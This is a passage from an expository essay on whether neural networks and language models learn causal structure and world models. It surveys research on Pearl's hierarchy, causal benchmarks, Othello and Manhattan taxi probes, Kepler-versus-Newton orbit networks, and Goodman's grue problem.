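Someone who only observes can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug that saves the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to a disease, while everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did.

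A third-level question in the same example is what share of the untreated patients who died would have been saved by the drug. The answer, about 2%, follows from the full description of how the disease and the drug work. No experiment could measure it directly, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels unanswered. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use different mathematics to reach a similar conclusion. They show that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of cases, a technical term for a negligibly small set.

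### Causal parrots

Pearl concluded in 2018 that deep learning was limited to association, the first level of his causal hierarchy. He argued that a system that only optimises some property of the observed data cannot get past that level, whichever property it optimises. Language models soon began to answer questions about interventions anyway, and sceptics had to explain how they did it.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Causal Parrots* that language models repeat causal facts that people have already worked out. A scientist can discover that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many cities and mountains, while a language model can pick up the same fact from Wikipedia. The model learns the fact as a pattern in which words follow which, but that pattern contains the answer to a question about intervention. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever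 a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error.

They tested several models on 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, and two other models got 50% and 20%. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-3 got them all right. GPT-4 got them all right without examples, although an earlier version of the questions may have been in its training data.

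Another of their tests asked six questions about chains of invented things with names such as "quab" and "blaong". GPT-3 got none right, but GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4's answers are harder to explain as repetition, because no text contains facts about what quabs cause. GPT-4 could have learned the form of the argument from text, but a model that can apply that form to any words has learned a general rule, even if a simple one. Zečević and colleagues also accept that their conjecture is extremely difficult to prove, because someone would have to identify the training text behind each answer.

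Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend the sceptical view in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, arguing that language models produce explanations through learned associations between words. On this view, a model that reads about a wet lawn may suggest rain because people often write about the two together, without comparing rain with other possible causes, such as a sprinkler. Much of their case rests on the fact that the models work by predicting the next word. That is weak evidence about what a model has learned, because the clock-arithmetic networks were also trained only to predict answers, yet they learned a trigonometric rule.

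### Learning to experiment by watching

Pearl changed his mind about text. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview held after the release of GPT-4, he said he had not considered that training text could contain causal information. Text describes interventions and what would have happened under other conditions, so a system trained on it is not limited to the first level, association.

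Pearl had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner facing a firing squad of two soldiers, who shoot at a captain's signal, would have lived if one of them had held his fire. After some prompting, it answered that the other soldier's shot would still have killed him. But Pearl maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need the same prompting again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure, though he did not report testing that prediction. The prediction is about abstraction, because a system that had learned the structure would treat both stories as the same problem.

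In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a network can learn how to discover causes just by watching someone else do it. They used simulated systems of five variables, with different causal links in each system. In the training recordings, an expert set each variable in turn, saw what else changed, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as high as possible. The network learned to predict the expert's next action and never acted during training.

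In every training system, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The network then acted in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. To do well, it had to discover this link through its own experiments, because watching the new system was not enough, and then use the link when told to raise E. It scored close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, including two based on correlations.

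In a larger version with ten variables, only five mattered at a time, and a cue showed which ones. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

These results are consistent with the theorem about levels, because the recordings contained interventions. They do contradict the assumption that a system that learns passively has only observational data. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data are still experimental when someone reads them in a scientific paper instead of doing the experiment.

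In another task, explanations determined which property a network used to choose between objects. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the network had to pick the odd one out. During training, the correct object was always unique in all three ways, so the examples could not show which property mattered. Some networks also learned to predict short explanations that mentioned only one property. When the researchers later separated the properties, networks trained on explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

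Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, was also tested on a related task. It received four example games in which two of the properties mattered, then a game in which the third one did. Chinchilla could work out and use the new property, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. All these tests used small systems with few possible experiments and no feedback loops, so they do not show that the same approach would work in a system such as an economy.

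### What a robust agent must have learned

A network can learn to find causes, and it may have to do so to cope with change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that, under certain conditions, any agent that does well enough under a large enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

In the theorem's setting, the environment is a list of variables, some of which cause others. An agent sees some of them, makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on the variables. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average. The theorem applies if the agent's regret is at most δ after every "local" intervention, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a set amount, and after every random mixture of such interventions.

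If so, someone who knows the scoring rule can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers all the variables that affect the score, including those that do so only by affecting what the agent decides. If P is the true probability of a variable's value given its direct causes, and P′ is the reconstructed one, then

|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ)

The bound γ is zero when δ is zero, and it grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An agent that always makes the best decision therefore reveals the exact model, while an agent with some regret may leave out the weakest causal links.

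The proof depends on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether the pool will be full. A correct bet on "full" wins 3 points and a correct bet on "not full" wins 1, so "full" is the better bet whenever the chance of a full pool is above 0.25. We tell the agent that someone will buy all the ice cream with probability q, and that otherwise the pool will be closed and empty. The chance of a full pool is then

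q × P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1))

As we raise q from 0, a perfect agent switches from "not full" to "full" when this product reaches 0.25. The true value of P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) is 0.5, so the agent switches at q = 0.5. We can recover the probability it used by dividing 0.25 by the q at which it switched, which gives 0.5. An agent that mistook the correlation for a cause would use 0.82 instead and switch at about q = 0.30. At q = 0.4, this second agent would bet on "full" and win 0.6 points on average, while a bet on "not full" would win 0.8.

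We can then repeat the test while preventing the kiosk from selling out. The perfect agent again switches at q = 0.5, so ice cream makes no difference to the pool. The full proof repeats this test for each variable in turn, using interventions to hold the others fixed. It starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works back to their causes.

Several assumptions limit the result:

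- The agent's decision must not change the variables that its score depends on. Betting on a full pool meets this condition, but driving a car does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
- The best decision must depend on what the environment is like. Otherwise the agent would not need to know anything about it.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes the result stronger, because coping with unknown changes is at least as hard.
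- The proof excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as one in which a variable changes how much the score varies but not its average.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue goals through a series of actions. It also shows that an agent whose goals involve only the immediate result of each action can behave perfectly without learning how its actions change the environment.

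The theorem also implies a limit on networks trained only on observations. A network trained only on observations of the kiosk and the pool lacks the information to distinguish between the three accounts, so no design or training method can make it reliable after every intervention. Richens and Everitt describe causal discovery as a hidden part of the problem of adapting to new conditions.

This does not show which categories the network uses, however. Someone has already chosen weather, ice cream and pool as the variables, and infers the agent's model in those terms. An agent that used quite different quantities internally would pass the same test, as long as it made the same decisions. "Learned a causal model" here means that the agent's decisions contain the same information as the model, so the agent need not have anything inside it that stands for "weather".

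### Finding the variables in raw data

A camera records pixels, not variables such as "hot day" and "full pool". Causal representation learning tries to recover the causal variables from such raw data. It is closely related to "disentangling" data, which means separating the underlying factors that make one image differ from another. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) treats disentangling as a causal question too. Richens and Everitt see their theorem as a justification for causal representation learning, since strong guarantees of robustness require a causal model.

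A simple machine shows why the task is difficult. It has two hidden dials, a and b, and a screen that displays two numbers:

p = a + b and q = a − b

Suppose the dials move independently, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. If we plot many pairs of p and q, they form a round cloud. p and q are also independent, and each follows a bell curve. Someone who sees only the screen can't tell whether the machine has dials for a and b or dials that control p and q directly, however many readings they collect.

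We can sometimes solve this by assuming that the hidden variables are independent. Suppose each dial can only be at +1 or −1. The screen then has four possible readings: (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Since one of p and q is always zero when the other is not, they are not independent, so we can reject them and recover a and b. But the assumption fails in many of the cases that matter, because causal variables often depend on each other, as ice cream sales depend on the weather.

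An intervention works even with the bell curves. If someone holds dial a at zero, then p = b and q = −b, so the round cloud collapses to the line p + q = 0. We can then tell that the person held p + q, which equals 2a, fixed. Holding b at zero identifies p − q in the same way. We still don't know the dials' names or scales, since a dial marked from 0 to 10 could produce the same readings as one marked from 0 to 100. If every intervention moved both dials together, we could not separate them.

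The variables we recover therefore depend on what someone can change. If the machine had knobs for p and q, the same method would have recovered p and q. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that human causal knowledge is also shaped by what people can do and what they want. When a vase breaks, a physicist could describe cracks spreading through countless molecules, but most people would say the cat knocked it off the shelf. People also group objects into types, so someone who knows what happens to a dropped cup can guess what will happen to a dropped bowl. A network that learned from other kinds of intervention could have an accurate causal model with variables that people would not choose.

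### Tests on language models

A researcher can test a language model's causal reasoning separately from its knowledge of causal facts by leaving those facts out of the question. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems. Each problem lists the correlations among two to six variables with names such as A and B, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows from them. The claim follows only if it is true in every causal account that fits the correlations.

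For example, suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables. The only causal explanation that fits is that A and B both cause C, so the claim that A causes C is valid. Several explanations fit the correlations between the kiosk, the pool and the weather, so the claim that the weather causes the full pool does not follow from those correlations, even though it is true.

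The 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested on Corr2Cause problems did little better than guessing. Further training on these problems helped, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. Renaming a variable from A to Z doesn't affect what causes what, so a model that changes its answer when the name changes has sorted the problems partly by their wording, just as a last-digit network sorts numbers by how people write them.

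The PC algorithm is a standard procedure for solving these problems. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, outright or once other variables are held fixed. Next it looks for common effects, like C in the example, which determine the direction of some links. Finally, it works out any other directions that follow from those. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, turned these steps into a series of questions and gave them to language models one at a time. All five models they tested improved, and they still did better when the variables were renamed or the problems reworded. The models could evidently carry out the steps, but the researchers had supplied the method.

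Newer models need less help of this kind. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) tested reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini on the same benchmark. It compared their written reasoning with the answers of conventional models to find which steps give the reasoning models their advantage. The near-chance scores of 2023 are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

Another test, *CLADDER*, has more than 10,000 questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. A program that follows his rules calculates the correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared people with four language models on problems in which several causes share one effect. For instance, if the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. The models varied widely, and GPT-3.5's answers were often nonsensical.

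*CLEAR-3K* (2025) tests whether models can tell an explanation from a statement that merely sounds related. "Ice floats on water" and "ice is frozen water" are both true and share most of their words, but the second does not explain the first. The 21 models tested tended to rely on this kind of overlap. Small models rejected too many real explanations, while larger ones accepted too many false ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none reached 0.55. This looks like the same kind of shortcut as in the star and moon pictures, because related words often do go with real explanations. However, models have improved a great deal on other reasoning tests since the study came out in June 2025.

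Learning causes matters more in practice when a language model can act. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, studied agents that work through connected services, such as an online shop's systems for orders, payment, stock and shipping. Payment may always come before shipping in the shop's logs, but that pattern doesn't establish whether payment authorises shipping, affects it through the stock system, or is triggered along with it by some hidden event. The answer determines whether an agent can ship a replacement without a new payment.

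Song and Cai prove that a model fitted only to such logs cannot avoid error in predicting the effects of interventions if a common cause is left uncontrolled, as with the ice cream and the pool. The agent can recover the links between services more easily as it sees the results of more actions. In their tests, causal information helped most where the services' specifications stated what each action required and would change. In conversations and stories, agents often ignored a plain list of causal links unless they were also given a short prompt on how the list mattered to the decision.

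## Does a network that predicts well learn the mechanism behind the data?

A network can predict accurately without learning the mechanism that produces its data. In the early 1600s, for example, Johannes Kepler worked out that every planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could then predict where the planets would be, but not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned Newton's law, Kepler's ellipses, or something no astronomer has used. Researchers often describe this as the question of which world model a network has, meaning its internal representation of a domain's states and how they change.

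### A network trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On solar systems it had never seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a method that repeats each planet's last position.

In Newton's account, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planet and the sun. The pull between them is

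F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning they briefly trained it further on the new task of predicting the force on a planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and the network's answers for the other points were poor.

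They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its answers implied, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas:

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
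| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five leave out distance. To check that the search could find Newton's law, the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then found the law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different data. The formulas clearly rule out Newton's law, but they are weaker evidence that the network had no single rule. The search could only use the two masses and the distance, so it could return a different strange formula for each sample even if the network followed one consistent rule based on other quantities. Someone trying to describe the last-digit rule in terms of prime factors would have the same trouble.

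The researchers ran a small version of the test on three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at about ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the others. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but the prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that the law applied. All three date from the first half of 2025, so newer models may do better.

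### How the inductive bias probe works

The force test covers only one quantity. To test a whole set of states, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which measures how a network extends new labels from a few examples. When the number of states is finite, it works as follows:

1. Propose a set of states, such as all the possible positions on a game board.
2. Toss a coin for each state to label it 0 or 1.
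3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 inputs, each with the label of its state.
4. Record the copy's answers for other inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
6. Compare the answers for many pairs of inputs.

The comparison gives two scores, which correspond to respecting state and distinguishing state:

R-IB = the probability of the same answer, given that the states are the same

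D-IB = the probability of different answers, given that the states are different

The labels are random, so the network can't predict them from its earlier training. But if it already sorts inputs by the proposed states, it will give a new input the same label as other inputs in its state.

For example, suppose someone starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. R is a step to the right and L is a step to the left. The input is the list of moves, and the proposed state is the final position. The coin tosses give position 2 the label 0 and position 3 the label 1. Three networks see two training examples, R with label 0 and RRRL with label 1, and then answer for all four inputs:

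| Moves | Final position | Network that sorts by position | Network that sorts by last move | Network that always answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RRL | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RR | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RRRL | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

R and RRL end at the same position, as do RR and RRRL. The network that sorts by position gives the same answer to both inputs in each of these pairs, while the one that sorts by last move gives different answers. In the other four pairs, the two inputs end at different positions. The network that sorts by position gives different answers in all four, and the one that sorts by last move does so in only two.

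The coin tosses could have come out in four ways, all equally likely. Averaged over all four, the scores are:

| Score | Sorts by position | Sorts by last move | Always answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The probe needs both scores because the network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB. Even a perfect learner has a D-IB of 0.5 here, because both positions get the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that a perfect learner scores 1 on both.

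The probe can only test states a researcher has thought of, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, so here it would miss the rule about the last move.

A solar system's state can vary continuously, so for orbits they used labels that were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. They then compared the network with a learner that had direct access to those quantities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

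### Boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to five types of network trained to predict moves along a line like the one in the example. The scores were high when the line had only a few positions and fell as it got longer. At five positions, every network's first choice of move was always legal, but the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. The best network, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), scored 0.78 and 0.92.

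They then tested a transformer trained on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The input is the list of moves so far, and the state is the board. The transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. A transformer not trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same.

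The networks seemed to group boards partly by which moves were legal. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards that allowed exactly the same moves, and 0.63 for pairs that allowed different moves. All five types of network showed this difference in Othello and on the line, where positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves but the two ends do not.

This grouping suits a network whose only task is to predict the next move, because it keeps only the information that task requires. Othello players also think about legal moves, but they would not call two boards the same position just because they allow the same legal moves. People therefore understand the network's category but rarely use it to classify positions.

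The networks still used information about the rest of the board. After further training to judge whether a board had more black or white discs, the Othello transformer got 95.6% right. The same design without the earlier Othello training got 75.4%.

Other researchers have looked for the board inside such a network using a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activity fitted to match some quantity, such as the contents of a square. (This is different from the inductive bias probe.) *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known case, Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves. Researchers could read the whole board from its activity. When they changed that activity to flip a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Linear probes worked well only when they classed discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about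 to move, rather than as black or white.

A probe might do well just by working out the board from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this by estimating a baseline: how much of the board is predictable without calculating which discs change colour. The linear probe was about 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network seems to keep track of the colour changes.

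The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose legal moves, but a network can do that without reliably using the board when it learns something new from a few examples, which is what the inductive bias probe tests.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A legal next move can be very weak evidence that a network is tracking anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random has a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

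"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tested transformers trained on directions for taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each ride gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some networks were trained on the shortest routes and others on random walks. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

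The researchers then applied two stricter tests. The compression test takes two routes that have reached the same intersection with the same destination. Whatever is legal after one is legal after the other, so the network should accept the same continuations. The distinction test takes routes in different states and checks whether the network can identify continuations that are legal after only one of them. A perfect score on each is 1:

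| Training data | Compression | Distinction (share of such continuations found) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Detours that replaced 10% of turns with random legal ones cut the shortest-route network's share of valid trips from 99% to 8%. The random-walk network had little trouble with this, but its share of valid trips fell to 74% when three-quarters of the turns were random.

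An Othello network trained on randomly generated games did well on the same two tests, but one trained on championship games failed to match most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a narrow part of what is legal, so more wrong rules fit them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that even a network trained on random games becomes less reliable as a game goes on, with its chance of making an illegal move rising to 7.1% near the end.

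Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion about the taxi network trained on random walks. They found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the network's activity when the taxi was there. They also altered that activity so that it represented the taxi at another intersection. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new location, which it never did without the change.

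According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of where it is on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and on long, unusual rides the signal for the true location becomes too weak to stand out. They examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network correctly identified the shared intersection in every pair but still failed the test on 94 of them. Strengthening the signal for the correct location raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

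They also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, like the grouping by legal moves in Othello. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn will probably still be legal. This grouping may therefore help the network use the map, although it had looked like a substitute for one.

This defence does not apply to the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of its intersections as reliably, so the original conclusion still seems right for that network.

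### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified three reasons why the orbit network had not learned about forces. The first was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, a separate symbol with a random starting representation. At first, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more similar than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so it had to learn from examples which bins were close together.

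The network learned the coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read them from the network's representations and got an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no better than always guessing the average. In the recovered map, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network can't calculate a force that depends on the square of the distance.

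In smaller experiments with a simple wave, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. A grid with twice as many bins therefore needs more than twice as much data to keep the shortfall the same.

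The simplest solution was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up as the network predicted each position from earlier ones, and the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slight errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens.

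Even then, the network did not learn about forces until the researchers changed a third thing, the number of earlier positions it could use. Newton's account needs only two. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and Δt is the time between observations, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term, in which a is the force on the planet divided by its mass, adds the bend caused by gravity. Suppose a planet moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time, with the sun at (0, 0). A straight line would take it next to (1.02, 0.20). In the units that Liu and colleagues used, a has a size of 1 here and points towards the sun, so the last term subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate. The planet arrives at (0.98, 0.20), still on its circular orbit.

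They trained networks that could use different numbers of earlier positions, then used linear probes to look for forces and for the measurements that describe an ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Earlier positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given 100 positions seems to identify the planet's ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did, while a network given only two has to compute the force, as in Newton's account. The Keplerian networks predicted better, especially far ahead, because using many positions reduces the effect of noise. Here, better prediction was therefore a sign that a network had learned Kepler's account rather than Newton's.

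*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another network that learned Kepler's third law from simulated orbits. The frequencies it learned fall with the size of the orbit as the law requires. Under this law, a planet four times as far from the sun takes eight times as long to go round.

The Keplerian approach does more than fit curves, although Liu and colleagues call it curve-fitting. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts Kepler's account with real curve-fitting, which just draws a smooth line through a planet's recorded positions in the sky. Kepler's account calculates where Earth and Mars are in space and derives Mars's position in the sky from that. A Keplerian network likewise has a general rule that works for any ellipse, including ones not in its training data.

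The rule uses different variables from Newton's. It describes a planet's state by an ellipse and a place on it, whereas Newton's uses a position and a velocity. As long as the sun's pull is known and nothing disturbs the planet, each description can be calculated from the other, so they sort orbits into the same states. A test that only checks which inputs share a state could not distinguish the two rules.

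The two kinds of network respond differently to an intervention. If an asteroid hits the planet and changes its speed, a network that uses two positions can predict correctly again as soon as it has two from after the impact. At that point, a network that uses 100 positions would still have 98 from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that forces are necessary for predicting situations unlike any in the training data.

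Their reply also leaves part of the original challenge unanswered. All their orbits had a sun of the same strength, so even the network that represented forces could not learn how the force depends on mass. And reading a force from a network's activity does not show that the network would use it to learn a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe measures. The study does show that a network without Newton's law can have a good rule of another kind. Here that rule was also a human one, and the researchers found it because they knew to look for ellipses.

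### Succeeding without an accurate model

Agents can also perform well without an accurate model of their surroundings. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that learn an internal simulator and use it to choose actions in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some image-based agents scored well even though their simulators' predictions became inaccurate within a few steps.

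To see what the simulator contributed, the researchers took one type of agent and removed the parts that estimate rewards and propose actions, so that it had to plan with the simulator alone. Its scores on the pole task and a similar pendulum task dropped sharply. Agents of the same type that had learned from exact positions and velocities instead of images kept their scores without those parts, because their simulators were accurate.

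Winning a game is also limited evidence that a player knows the rules, because a player needs only one working route to win. To show that a level is impossible, the player has to rule out every route. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, tested leading language models this way on one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, in which players have to discover the rules themselves. In this game, a block moves around a grid and casts spells to reach an exit, and almost every action uses part of a budget.

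The researchers rearranged two levels and searched every configuration the block could reach, about 900,000 in the first level and 1.4 million in the second. Winning took at least 19 units in the first and 36 in the second. They then set the budgets one unit lower, at 18 and 35, so neither level could be won.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each played both levels three times, with coding tools and up to eight attempts each time. The researchers also tested their own system, the Algebraic World Model, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5. Afterwards, they told each run that had given too high a minimum cost that a cheaper win existed, and let it try again:

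| System | Runs that called the level impossible | Correct minimum cost | Correct after the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Algebraic World Model | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

GPT-6 Astra had already won all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in a setup that let it run code. On the first altered level, it found a route with a cost of 22 and assumed that no route had a lower cost. In two runs it called the level impossible, and in one of those it later withdrew the claim. However, "undecided" was a reasonable answer for a player that had not ruled out every route, and the study had no human players for comparison. The low scores show that the models did not work out enough of the rules or did not reason far enough from them, but they do not show which.

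The Algebraic World Model uses the same language model as one of the systems it beat, so its advantage comes from its procedure. It writes each possible rule as a short program and cannot make another move until all its rules fit all its observations so far. It then merges rules that have something in common and translates them into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Merging the rules is a form of abstraction, and it improved predictions. In one game, the system had recorded that bumping into a wall reduces energy, but only for the two levels where it had seen this happen. The merged rule applied to every level. On screens the system had never seen, merging raised the share of valid changes that its rules accepted from 67–70% to more than 99%.

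The system's proofs depended on the accuracy of the rules it had learned. In all six runs, it proved that the level was impossible under those rules, but in two runs the rules were too strict and gave minimum costs of 20 and 47. In one, the system had missed that the block can collect fuel by growing over it. In the other, it had attributed a failed shot to its range, when the terrain had blocked it. The hint led the system to correct both errors.

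Pan and colleagues also checked whether the six proofs held in the real game, after these corrections and some adjustments of their own. Five did, but the sixth did not. It came from a run that had given the correct minimum cost of 19 from the start, but its rules let the block collect fuel where the game does not.

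## Why might a network's categories differ from ours?

A network's categories might differ from ours because training rewards correct answers, and people's categories are rarely the only ones that produce them. The orbit networks that learned ellipses used a category astronomers have had since Kepler, but their training did not require a familiar one. A four-step argument holds that we should expect unfamiliar ones:

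1. Any limited set of examples fits many rules, and those rules use different categories.
2. Which categories a learner extends to new cases depends on what it treats as similar.
3. People's sense of similarity comes from evolution, bodies and culture. A network's comes from its architecture, its training objective and its data.
4. Networks do make successful predictions from features that people do not use.

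The argument's conclusion is that networks' abstractions rest on non-human categories. The four steps firmly support this for some of a network's abstractions, but not for most or all of them. Much of the argument comes from the philosopher Cameron Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman used an invented word to show that the same evidence can fit conflicting predictions. Choose a future date t, say 1 January 2040. An object is "grue" if somebody observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. "Bleen" is the other way round:

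| Category | Observed before t | Not observed before t |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |

Every emerald anyone has examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so these stones fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if a miner digs up an emerald in 2041, the first rule predicts that it will be green and the second that it will be blue. No emerald has to change colour, because the rules differ only in their predictions about stones nobody has seen yet.

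Grue looks like a trick because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start with. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definitions of green and blue are the ones that need a date:

| Category | Observed before t | Not observed before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" is entrenched, meaning they have used it more often in predictions that came true. His account describes how people choose between the two words but gives little reason to think they choose correctly, since, as Buckner points out, that record might be an accident of history.

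An untrained network has no past predictions, so entrenchment can't steer it towards green. Language models are a partial exception, since they learn from text in which people use "green" very often and "grue" mostly in philosophy. No network is likely to learn grue itself. The last-digit rule is a more realistic example of a competing rule that fits the same evidence.

### What counts as similar

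Examples alone can't settle which category a learner extends. Quine, in *Natural Kinds* (1969), argued that people and animals rely on an inborn sense of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without this "prior spacing of qualities", as Quine called it, no animal could learn a habit, because all things would seem equally similar.

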